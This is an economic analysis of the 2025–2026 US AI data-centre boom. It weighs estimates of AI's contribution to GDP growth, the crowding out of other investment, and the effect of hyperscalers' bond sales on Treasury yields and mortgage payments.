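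The Bank of Italy economists also expect the finished data centres to add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment. A ChatGPT subscription sold to a household counts in GDP, as does cloud computing sold to a foreign company. The same service sold to an American car maker does not count directly, because its value is already in the price of the car. Their forecast assumes that data centres run near capacity at October 2025 rental prices and that most of their output goes to final users. They say no data exist on how much does.

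The evidence so far points to a smaller effect. The three largest public clouds had combined revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters, growing at well above 20% a year. The increase was more than $60 billion, or at least 0.2% of GDP, though some of it came from sales abroad or business customers, whose purchases do not count directly in GDP. Other data centre operators would add to the total.

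### Growth without the boom

These figures don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, as Furman noted when he published the 92% figure. He reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, which "in very rough terms" might have made up about half of AI's contribution. On that guess, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been about 0.8% or 0.9%, rather than 0.1%.

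All of an electrician's work on a data centre counts towards GDP, but all of it is a gain to the economy only if she would otherwise have been unemployed. In that case, her spending also supports local shops.

Economists call this knock-on effect a multiplier, and for AI it is probably small outside construction. Chinn writes on the economics blog Econbrowser that few American products could replace the imported equipment. If a company cancelled an order for GPU servers, it would not buy American ones instead, and few American workers would lose income.

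Goldman's Jessica Rindels estimated the indirect effects in an August 2026 note. Rindels thinks that both the usual talk of crowding out and claims about AI's contribution to growth are exaggerated. The estimate includes about $50 billion of other spending displaced, extra consumption by people whose shares have risen, and the squeeze on household incomes from higher prices for electricity and other goods. News reports give different results. According to 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), these effects together lower AI's contribution to 2026 growth by about 0.1 percentage points, while 方 reports 0.1 points as AI's whole contribution. The first report is more likely to be accurate because it quotes Rindels at length. In either case, Goldman sees AI as a minor source of measured GDP growth.

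### The third quarter of 2026

US growth has been uneven since the boom began. It was weak in the first quarter of 2025 and strong in the second, then fell to 0.2% in the fourth. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 2.2%. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had estimated.

AI investment accounted for a large part of third-quarter GDP growth before subtracting imports. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Since equipment is roughly 2.5% of GDP and software 2.3%, together they contributed about 1.2 percentage points to growth. The revision raised that contribution.

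AI investment adds little to GDP growth once imports are subtracted. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter GDP as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. If Euler's estimate that these imports subtracted 1.5 percentage points from growth is right, AI investment added about 1.5 points, a third of all growth, and its net contribution was close to zero.

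Chinn's figures probably understate AI investment's contribution to growth because they leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, the most domestic part of the spending. Some of the imported equipment may also still have been in warehouses. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), Hamilton attributed most of the difference from the previous quarter to rising inventories, and Euler's analysts linked the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due in December. Equipment bought early to avoid the tariff would count as an import in the third quarter but not as equipment investment until later.

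Slok's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from Apollo, gives a much higher figure for 2026. It attributes 1.3 points of about 2% cumulative growth over three quarters to AI investment, or about 1.7 points of 2.7% at an annual rate. This is best read as a gross figure, because Slok mentions no deduction for imports and says software and computers led the contribution. It is in line with the other gross estimates for the year.

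Consumer and military spending also contributed to growth in the third quarter. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the first estimate, and military spending grew at 11.7% because of the war with Iran. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, said the AI build-out was supporting the economy but was "not the only thing driving economic growth" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

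### Consumption that rests on AI shares

Some of the consumer spending may depend on AI, because people who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise. Goldman estimates that gains in AI shares added 0.4 points to consumer spending growth over the year to October 2026, equal to 0.25% of GDP, or about $80 billion. If that is right, AI may have added more to growth through the stock market than through the net effect of building data centres.

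To estimate how much rising share prices add to consumer spending, analysts multiply the rise in share values by the fraction of it that households spend, which nobody can observe directly. If households gained $2.7 trillion and spent three cents of each dollar, they would spend an extra $81 billion. At two cents it would be $54 billion, and at five cents $135 billion. Analysts also have to decide how much of the rise in share prices was due to AI.

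Baker thinks the effect is much larger. Total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, too little to support consumption growth of 3.8%, so Baker concludes that richer households are probably spending their stock market gains. Consumption did outpace wages, but Baker compares a single quarter's pace with a full year of wages and has no way to separate AI shares from other shares. Households were also saving little, at 3.6% of income in September, though the rate rose to 4.1% in October as consumer spending stalled.

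Goldman's figure is the better rough central estimate because it isolates AI shares. Hatzius expects the effect to fade gradually over the next year if share prices do as well as Goldman's strategists predict, and faster if AI shares keep falling.

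## Whether other investment has fallen

Total business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to Rainey, and Furman finds that it has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982. But investment outside AI has been weak since the beginning of 2025, and by several measures it has shrunk. Economists disagree about how much of that weakness AI caused.

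### The size of the fall

Krugman finds that since the start of 2023, business investment in information processing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP, while all other investment has fallen. He also reproduces a chart by the investor Steve Rattner in which spending on data centres grows while construction of housing, offices and factories declines. Krugman's categories are imprecise because he counts all software as technology, whether or not it concerns AI, and counts data centre buildings as "other" investment. Including those buildings makes the fall in non-AI investment look smaller than it was.

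Furman excludes a narrower set of investments (data centres, computers and communications equipment) and finds that the rest of private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That 0.7-point drop is equal to about $230 billion a year at a GDP of about $33.1 trillion.

Companies and households still invest more dollars outside AI than they did before. This investment rose from about $4.8 trillion in 2023–24, when GDP averaged about $28.5 trillion, to $5.3 trillion. That is an increase of 11%, much of it due to inflation, while the economy grew by 16%. Investment outside AI has therefore fallen relative to GDP, but not in dollars.

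Inflation-adjusted investment has fallen outright in some categories. Chinn reports in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) that business investment is below its recent peak, excluding AI-related equipment, software, data centres and power structures. Chinn estimated quarterly data centre and power construction from annual figures, so the exact timing is uncertain. Baker finds that construction outside data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that housing investment fell in six of the past seven quarters.

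The gloomiest figure comes from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which found that investment in computers and communications equipment rose 61% in the fourth quarter of 2025 while investment in other equipment fell 17% (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). These appear to be annual rates, in which case investment in other equipment fell by about 4.5% within the quarter. Equipment spending varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so Baker's observation that it has barely risen in two years is a safer guide.

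| Investment outside AI | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, share of GDP | 2023–24 to 2026 | 16.8% to 16.1% | Furman |
| Non-residential construction except data centres and power, after construction costs | Past year | −13% | Furman |
| Factories, after construction costs | Past year | −22% | Furman |
| Offices and warehouses, after construction costs | Past year | −13% each | Furman |
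| Equipment other than computers, after inflation | Past two years | Barely up | Baker |
| Housing, after inflation | Third quarter of 2026 | −3.3% annual rate | Baker |

The recent decline in housing investment was smaller than the number of falling quarters suggests. It rose at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter and fell at 3.3% in the third, so it shrank by less than 0.2% over the half-year. Baker expects it to fall further in the fourth quarter, because most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in September and October.

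Company accounts show a similar divide. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) used the tone of executives' remarks on earnings calls to measure how optimistic listed American companies were about AI. All the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were optimistic about it.

### Foreign money in the 1990s and now

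Krugman's best evidence that a fall in other investment is unusual comes from the 1990s, when foreign money allowed other investment to rise alongside technology investment. Balance-of-payments data show whether that money is missing now.

The current-account deficit measures a country's net borrowing from abroad, which is the amount by which its payments to foreigners for goods, services and income exceed its receipts. In the late 1990s the American deficit grew from about 1.5% of GDP to about 4%. The recent figures below come from the BEA's *U.S. International Transactions, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025), *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026) and *International Transactions* (2026).

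| Quarter | Current-account deficit | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | $439.8 billion | 5.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | $251.3 billion | 3.3% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $221.1 billion | about 2.8% |
| First quarter 2026 | $212.6 billion | 2.7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $246.0 billion | 3.0% |

The figures up to the middle of 2026 support Krugman. The trade deficit was very large in early 2025 because companies were stocking up on imports before new tariffs, and it has not surged since. Furman finds that AI imports have soared but the rest of the trade deficit has shrunk, leaving the total roughly unchanged.

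AI spending rose by about 1.3% of GDP above its trend and other investment fell by 0.7% of GDP, so total investment rose by about 0.6%. If foreign borrowing did not change, American households, companies and governments must have saved that much more. On this rough count, lower investment elsewhere funded about half of the AI boom and higher saving funded the rest.

Newer data suggest that the trade deficit is widening. The inflation-adjusted deficit reached an annual rate of $1.32 trillion in the third quarter, according to Baker, close to the record of $1.35 trillion from early 2025. Econbrowser reports that the goods deficit then rose from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October. If the deficit stayed that much higher for a year, the increase would equal about 0.5% of GDP, and the boom would begin to resemble that of the 1990s. But this is only one month of data, and BEA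 will not publish the third-quarter current account until 18 December.

The two booms differ in government borrowing as well as foreign money. The federal budget moved from deficit to surplus during the 1990s, which added to national saving. The government now borrows heavily, and that would squeeze private investment even without AI.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate

The main opposing estimate comes from the August 2026 note by Rindels and her Goldman Sachs colleague David Mericle, which Axios summarises. They count AI as 10% of business fixed investment and 15% of equipment investment, and look for displacement in three places.

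Some of the crowding out happens inside technology budgets. Hyperscalers cut other projects to pay for data centres, and companies that buy AI services cut back on other software. This has little effect on GDP, because the money moves from one technology purchase to another. It also has little to do with the critics' complaint about lost investment in houses and factories.

Construction is more relevant to that complaint, because the higher margins on data centres draw workers and machinery away from other projects.

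The rest of the displacement comes through borrowing. Hyperscalers have issued so much debt that other companies must pay more to borrow. Rindels and Mericle put the increase at only 0.05 percentage points, so they estimate that $10 billion of investment was lost this way.

Their total for displaced spending is about $50 billion, roughly a fifth of the $230 billion gap in Furman's figures. If both numbers are right, something other than AI explains most of the fall.

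The $10 billion figure is the part of Goldman's estimate most likely to be out of date. If a 0.05-point rise in rates reduced investment by $10 billion, a full point would reduce it by about $200 billion, assuming that the effect grows in proportion. Baker reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about one point over the past year and that most commentators blame AI for most of the rise, though Baker has doubts. If the commentators are right, Goldman's estimate implies an eventual loss of investment nearly as large as Furman's gap. Little of that loss could have appeared in the third-quarter figures, because much of the rise in rates was so recent.

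There is also evidence that companies' investment is not very sensitive to interest rates. *The Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* (Drechsel, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms' investment hardly responds to monetary policy, with a strong response in only about 5% of observations. That supports a small estimate for companies, but it does not cover housing, where buyers depend on mortgages.

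### Why the timing alone does not prove a cause

A former economic official in the Biden administration argued in The New York Times that AI is partly causing the weakness in the rest of the economy. The American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* calls the essay fundamentally misguided. Other investment's share of GDP has fallen while AI's has risen, but these trends can't settle the argument because other things happened in the same years.

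Other equipment investment fell in a quarter when AI investment rose, but Pantheon's result does not show what would have happened without AI. Parts prices and borrowing costs would have been different, and companies might have bought more of the other equipment. The newsletter Slow Boring makes a similar criticism of people who subtract AI from GDP growth and assume that everything else would have been the same without it.

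Cause and effect could also run the other way. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data centres push interest rates up, but lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. If housing investment fell for reasons unrelated to AI, the fall freed savings and builders that AI companies could then use.

Several rival causes could explain part of the fall, and each would leave a different trace.

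| Rival cause | Investment it would reduce | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Equipment and buildings that need imported parts or metals | Projects with few imported inputs hold up better |
| Deportations | Housing and other construction | Building falls most where many builders were immigrants, even far from data centres |
| Iran war | Industries that use a lot of fuel, and borrowers hurt by inflation | The fall begins after February 2026 |
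| Federal Reserve rate increases | Housing and other long-lived assets | The fall follows actual or expected increases, in every region |
| End of factory subsidies | Factories | Offices and warehouses hold up |

Some of these came too late to be the original cause. The war began more than a year after construction outside data centres started to fall. The Federal Reserve was still preparing to raise rates in mid-November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*), so new increases cannot explain a decline that began in early 2025. But its increases of 2022 and 2023 may still be holding back property, and investors' expectations of new ones may already have raised mortgage rates.

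The timing also makes AI a better explanation for why the weakness has lasted than for why it started. Furman dates the rise in AI spending above trend to mid-2024, and that spending was still far below its present level when the other construction began to shrink.

Subsidies probably explain part of the fall in factory investment. Congress passed large subsidies for chip plants and clean energy in 2022, and factory construction roughly doubled over the next two years. It was likely to drop once companies finished those projects. Furman measures from 2023–24, in the middle of that boom, which makes the later decline look larger. But investment in offices and warehouses, which had no such subsidies, still fell 13%.

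Prices can help separate weak demand from scarce supply. If fewer companies want offices, contractors have to charge less. If data centres hire the contractors away, fewer offices go up but contractors charge more. Baker notes that housing vacancy rates rose in the third quarter, which suggests that weak demand is part of the problem there. Computer prices have risen sharply, which fits a shortage caused by AI. Tariffs and deportations also raise prices while reducing building, so prices can't be used to separate their effects from AI's.

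*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) compares American counties with more and fewer data centres. Companies may choose counties that were going to grow anyway, so the economists predicted where data centres would go from older geographic features and the growth of large data centres outside the United States. The geographic features were terrain that made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and the points where a data centre can connect to the cable.

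The study found that data centres raised total employment, construction employment, wages and the number of business establishments. House prices also rose, and electricity prices rose later. So data centres do not seem to shrink the local economy. But this is a limited test of crowding out. Construction employment includes the people building the data centres, so housebuilding could fall while the total rises. The comparison also misses any harm that reaches every county equally, such as higher mortgage rates, and any builders who came from counties further away.

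Furman tried to isolate AI's national effect by running FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, with and without the data centre boom, keeping other causes the same. He assumed that 75% of the extra equipment and construction was imported. In the model, the boom raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The extra spending was 1.3% of GDP and the domestic 25% of it was about 0.3%, so the effects on all other spending roughly cancelled out. Extra income raised some of that other spending, and higher interest rates reduced some, especially housing.

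This result is closer to Goldman's view than to Krugman's, but it is not strong evidence against crowding out. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses. He also warns that it handles supply chains and shocks to particular industries poorly, and a shortage of electricians is a shock of that kind.

### Investment that AI building adds

Building AI data centres can also raise other investment. A data centre needs electricity, so a utility may build a gas plant or a transmission line, and a company that makes electrical transformers may expand its factory.

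Power is the clearest American example. Construction in that sector, including oil and gas, rose 6% over the past year after adjusting for costs, and Furman thinks some of it is likely to serve data centres. The gain is small compared with the 13% fall in the rest of non-residential construction, a much larger category.

Chip investment seems to be rising mainly in Asia. Goldman Sachs tracks imports of chipmaking machinery into Taiwan and South Korea as an early sign of AI spending, and in August all its indicators were near their highest levels since 2022. American factory construction fell 22% over the past year, so any new plants that AI has prompted in the United States have not offset the decline in other factory construction.

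This extra investment makes displacement harder to measure. A gas plant built for a data centre counts as "other" investment in Krugman's totals, although nobody would have built it without AI. It can hide the loss of a factory or a block of flats of the same value. Furman's construction figures and Chinn's business investment series mostly avoid this problem by leaving out power, but they still include spending on things like expanding a transformer factory to supply data centres.

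## Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates for everyone else

The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage in the United States was 7.21% in early December 2026, up from 6.19% a year earlier, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). Mortgage rates follow the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which also rose by about one percentage point over the year. AI probably caused about a fifth of that rise, and companies' borrowing for AI accounts for only part of that fifth.

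### From spare cash to bonds

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their businesses. Their capital spending now uses nearly all of that cash, and at some companies exceeds it, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. They make up the difference largely by selling bonds.

The largest hyperscalers sold $121 billion of bonds in the US market in 2025, more than four times their yearly average for 2020–24. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) puts their dollar bond sales at $160 billion for the first nine months of 2026, citing AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Hyperscalers also borrow in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies, which made up more than a third of their bond sales by late June, according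 to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026). Microsoft had sold no bonds by then.

Bonds sold by AI firms worldwide made up about 8% of all bonds sold by non-financial companies in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026).

| Borrowing counted | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, US bonds | 2020–24, yearly average | $28 billion | Roytburg |
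| Five hyperscalers, US bonds | 2025 | $121 billion | Roytburg |
| Five hyperscalers, dollar bonds | January–September 2026 | about $160 billion | Newsroom America |
| Hyperscalers, bonds in all currencies | January to 26 June 2026 | about $170 billion | Aviva Investors |
| AI firms worldwide, bonds | 2023 | $79 billion | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| AI firms worldwide, bonds | 2025 | $243 billion | Aldasoro and colleagues |
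| AI-related debt worldwide | January–May 2026 | nearly $236 billion | Roytburg, from Morgan Stanley |
| AI-related debt worldwide | 2026, forecast | nearly $570 billion | Roytburg, from Morgan Stanley |

These bonds matter to the government because many of them run for decades, like its own long-term debt. The dollar bonds in AMRO's count last 16.5 years on average, and they equal a fifth of the $800 billion the Treasury raised in 10-, 20- and 30-year debt over the same months. Srini Ramaswamy of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that AI-related bonds equal 15% of everything the Treasury sells, giving more weight to bonds whose prices react strongly to interest rates, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). The bank Nomura puts technology companies' borrowing at 25% of Treasury bond sales, five times the previous year's figure,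 according to Mark's blog post *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher* (2026).

The hyperscalers' borrowing is much smaller than the federal deficit. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* reports that analysts expect them to issue about $250 billion of dollar bonds in 2026. In August the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, raised its estimate of the annual deficit to $2.1 trillion, more than eight times as much.

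### Three routes from a data centre to a mortgage

A ten-year Treasury yield is the average short-term interest rate investors expect over the ten years plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money for so long. AI can raise either part.

AI companies compete with the Treasury for savings. A pension fund that can earn 6.4% on a 30-year Alphabet bond may buy fewer Treasury bonds at 5.2%. The Treasury then has to offer a higher yield to sell its debt. Investors who fund mortgages also compare them with Treasuries, so mortgage rates rise too. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, calls this "reverse crowding out" because private borrowing is making government borrowing more expensive.

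In *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*, BNY judges the effect on Treasuries to be modest, with some direct evidence from its clients' holdings. Banks cut their Treasury holdings by 12% in 2026 and raised their holdings of highly rated corporate bonds by 9%. Part of this shift is mechanical, because a bank that buys a long corporate bond often sells a Treasury bond of similar length to keep its exposure to interest rates the same. Hyperscalers also paid more to borrow. Nvidia offered about 5 basis points above the yield on its existing bonds to sell new ones in June, while Amazon in July and Alphabet in August offered more than 20. But investment managers increased their Treasury holdings by over half, and demand at Treasury auctions stayed within its historical range.

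AI companies' bonds may compete less with Treasuries as the companies borrow more. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that hyperscalers' bonds now pay a larger premium over Treasuries, so investors are less likely to see the two as substitutes. AI companies' bonds would then compete more with those of other companies with similar credit ratings.

Expectations of faster growth from AI raise interest rates even if AI companies sell no bonds. People who expect AI to make them richer have less reason to save now, and companies that expect more customers want to borrow and expand.

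The evidence for this route is mixed. Minneapolis Fed economists Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano doubt that many households connect a richer economy with their own future income. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* looks at 43 days on which AI companies released significant new models. Long-dated yields tended to fall around those days, even though they rose by about one point over the whole period. A new model may make investors more uncertain about the future, which gives them a reason to save more. Because the comparison captures only surprises, it would miss a slow change in expectations between releases.

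The AI boom can raise interest rates by adding to inflation. Data centre construction increases spending, and so do shareholders who feel richer. McKay estimates that the rise in share prices since ChatGPT's release adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. AI also raises some prices directly. Apple increased the price of the iPad Air by 25% in June, citing the cost of memory chips. If inflation stays high as a result, the Federal Reserve raises its short-term rate, and investors demand higher yields on longer bonds in anticipation.

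### Yields and Federal Reserve policy in 2026

In February the CBO assumed that the ten-year yield would average 4.1% in 2026, according to Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026). By mid-September it had reached 5%. The 30-year yield reached 5.26% in mid-August, its highest since 2007, even though inflation reports had been mild, according to Axios' *What rising Treasury yields are telling us* (2026).

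On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. The ten-year yield kept climbing and reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in October, and the ten-year yield fell to 4.94% by the end of the month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026).

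The yield had climbed back to 5.09% by 3 December, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Mostly Hold Steady* (2026). Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that two days earlier, investors were treating another quarter-point Federal Reserve rate increase on 9 December as certain. On 4 December the government reported that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Mortgage rates fell by only 0.07 points, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*, which notes that the Federal Reserve has put inflation ahead of job growth.

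### How much of the rise analysts attribute to AI

| Who | Method | Period | AI's part in higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Warsh, Federal Reserve chair | Judgement | 2026 | One of three causes, no size given |
| ING | Strategists' breakdown of causes | Rise to 5.34% | About a fifth, mostly from growth expectations |
| Bank of America | Estimated effect of corporate bond sales | 2026 to August | Part of 0.3 points |
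| Goldman Sachs | Estimated effect on other companies' borrowing costs | To August 2026 | 0.05 points |
| Lotfi Karoui, PIMCO | Model that splits the yield into its two parts | 27 February to 27 May 2026 | Part of 0.13 points, out of a rise of 0.51 |
| AMRO | Days with new AI bonds compared with other days | January 2023 to October 2026 | 0.038 points on the day of each sale |
| Robin Brooks | Saving by each sector, and the November fall in AI shares | 1990 to November 2026 | Little or none |

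Answering a reporter's question in September, Warsh attributed higher yields to hyperscalers' borrowing, a stronger economy and the war with Iran. "The competition for capital is real," Warsh said. Warsh did not mention the federal deficit, which is the reason most bond investors give. That is not evidence that the deficit matters less than AI, because Warsh generally leaves budget policy to Congress. The first two causes also overlap, since AI is one reason the economy has been strong.

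ING's estimate is more useful because it separates the effect of borrowing from AI's other effects on yields. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the bank attributes about 70% of AI's effect to expected productivity growth and 25% to AI companies' debt. On this estimate, AI accounts for 20 basis points of the past year's one-point rise in yields, with 14 from growth expectations and 5 from borrowing. The article does not give ING's method, so the split is best treated as informed judgement. ING still ranks inflation and government deficits as the main causes, and notes that yields are also rising in Europe and Japan.

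Bank of America's figure of 0.3 points is higher, but Mark's post describes it as the effect of all the extra corporate debt, so the part due to AI borrowing must be smaller.

Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, finds that three quarters of the spring rise in yields came from investors expecting higher short-term rates. Only a quarter came from the term premium, where the effect of extra bond sales should appear. Karoui concludes that the talk of AI driving yields is overstated. The calculation limits how much bond sales could have raised yields in those three months. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because AI could also raise expected short-term rates through growth expectations and the central bank's response, and Karoui attributes that part of the rise to changing views of Federal Reserve policy. The calculation also starts just before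 the Iran war and ends before the ten-year yield passed 5%.

Karoui's data also show that, excluding hyperscalers, 30-year bonds make up under 10% of the highly rated corporate debt on sale, the lowest share in several years. Other companies may be avoiding the maturities that hyperscalers favour, which would be a sign of displacement, or they may not want to lock in high rates for 30 years.

AMRO's study is the most direct test of the effect of borrowing. Leilei Lu and Fan Xia examined 14 bond sales by the five hyperscalers, after excluding two others that fell on the same days as major economic news. The ten-year yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. Most of the increase was in the yield after inflation, and the term premium rose by 2.5 basis points. Expected inflation and expected short-term rates showed no statistically significant change. Competition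 for savings should produce this pattern, though Lu and Xia think signs of more AI investment also played a part.

If all of those increases had lasted, the 14 sales would have added about 53 basis points. They probably didn't all last, because recent research at the Bank for International Settlements suggests that the effect of a single sale fades quickly. But investors often expect large sales and may push yields up beforehand, which the study would miss. Companies also choose when to sell, and 14 days is a small sample. The study shows that borrowing can move yields, but not how much of the year's rise came from borrowing.

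These estimates suggest that AI borrowing has added 5 to 10 basis points to long-term rates, and that AI's total effect on those rates is about 20 basis points. The borrowing figure comes from ING and Goldman Sachs, with some allowance for Bank of America's higher estimate. If Goldman's estimate of lost investment scales up in proportion, a 20-basis-point rise would eventually reduce investment by about $40 billion, a sixth of the gap in Furman's figures.

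### Whether the deficit explains the rise instead

Brooks, an economist who writes about currencies and government debt, argues that the federal deficit is responsible and has tested this in two ways.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, compares the saving and investment of households, companies and government. A sector that invests more than it saves must borrow the difference from the others or from abroad. During the technology boom around 2000, non-financial companies went from saving more than they invested to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing matched the current-account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still saving more than they invested, while the government was borrowing heavily.

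This is good evidence that the deficit takes far more of the country's savings than companies do. It is weaker evidence about what caused the latest rise in yields, because that depends on what changed. Suppose companies as a whole save $500 billion more than they invest. Hyperscalers then invest another $300 billion, and other companies cut investment by $200 billion because borrowing has become more expensive. Companies are still net savers, by $400 billion, yet AI spending has raised interest rates and displaced other investment. Brooks's data also stop in March, before much of the year's borrowing.

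The other test uses the fall in AI shares in early November. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, reasons that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have dropped when investors lost some confidence in AI. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the rate that markets imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not, and Brooks concludes that worry about government debt is keeping it high.

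A fall in share prices does not reduce borrowing, however. A company whose shares drop still has to pay for the data centres it is building. It may even borrow more, since selling new shares at a low price raises less money. Alphabet, for instance, announced an $80 billion share sale earlier in the year. The episode is therefore almost no evidence about competition for savings. Testing that would require a cut in companies' spending plans.

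The fall in shares is a better test of the other two routes, because lower share prices should reduce both growth expectations and shareholders' spending. That test does not clearly favour Brooks. Shares began to recover on 25 November, and mortgage rates rose every day from then until 1 December, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Jump Higher*. Rates and shares would move together if the growth and spending routes were at work, but they also do so whenever nervous investors move from shares into Treasuries and back again. The rate Brooks relies on covers roughly 2036 to 2046, so it leaves out the decade in which most of the construction would take place.

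Reuters reports that yields after inflation have risen while expected inflation has stayed fairly steady, a pattern analysts interpret in different ways. Jonathan Hill of Barclays considers it consistent with an AI investment boom. But large government deficits would also raise yields after inflation, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. ING notes that the ten-year yield after inflation is about 2.9%, compared with 4% at the height of the dot-com boom.

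### The neutral rate

Economists also ask whether AI has raised the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If it has, borrowing could stay expensive even after inflation returns to normal, because the Federal Reserve would need a higher rate to keep the economy steady. Economists can't observe the neutral rate directly, so they infer it from how growth and inflation behave.

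McKay and Arellano think AI raises the neutral rate in the short and medium run, but they think other changes have offset much of the effect. Private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has shrunk as AI investment has grown. Arellano adds that technology is about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. In many economic models the neutral rate depends on how fast consumption grows, so a boom concentrated in technology should raise it less than a broad one.

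The more AI investment displaces other investment, the less it pushes up interest rates. If data centres simply replace housing investment, total investment and the demand for savings barely change, so the neutral rate is unlikely to rise much. If housing recovered while AI investment kept growing, total investment would jump, putting more upward pressure on rates.

Evidence from other countries suggests that AI spending displaces less investment. Aldasoro and colleagues compared 32 economies and found that those better prepared to adopt AI tend to have higher total investment as a share of GDP. They infer that business investment has not come at the expense of housing or public projects. The comparison is loose because well-prepared countries differ from the others in many ways. It also would not detect a rise in interest rates that affected better- and worse-prepared countries alike.

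AI could eventually lower interest rates if it lets companies produce more with the same workers, because that could hold down inflation and give central banks room to cut. McKay thinks AI has so far added more to demand than to the economy's capacity. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that a central bank would keep rates too low if it overestimated AI's effect on productivity, and too high if it underestimated it. The Federal Reserve has set up an internal group to study AI's implications for its policy, and the group is due to report by the end of 2026.

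### Why houses give way before chips

Higher interest rates are more likely to deter housebuyers than AI companies. Most of what a server must earn in a year covers depreciation, so a one-percentage-point rise in the return funders want increases the amount it must earn by less than 5%. By contrast, the one-percentage-point rise in mortgage rates over the past year increased the monthly payment on a new loan by 11%.

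If data centre spending barely responds to interest rates, housebuyers and developers of long-lived buildings will do most of the cutting back when savings are scarce and rates rise. The Federal Reserve would also have to slow housing more to achieve the same reduction in total spending.

AI companies may become more sensitive to interest rates. Chinn notes in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* that business investment kept rising in 2022 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly. Companies were then paying for more of it out of their own cash, which felt cheap regardless of bond yields. Now that they borrow, each project has to earn at least the bond yield, plus a premium for riskier companies. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose from about 30 to 150 basis points in a year.

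### What the increase costs a housebuyer

The monthly payment on a fixed-rate mortgage is

payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the loan, r is the yearly interest rate divided by 12, and n is the number of months. For a $400,000 loan over 30 years at 7.21%, r is 0.601% and n is 360. The table compares the payment at that rate with what the buyer would pay if AI had not raised rates, assuming that mortgage rates move one for one with Treasury yields.

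| Mortgage rate | Monthly payment | Saving against 7.21% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.21%, early December 2026 | $2,718 | |
| 7.16%, without 5 basis points from AI borrowing | $2,704 | $14 |
| 7.01%, without 20 basis points from AI in total | $2,664 | $54 |
| 6.19%, a year earlier | $2,447 | $271 |

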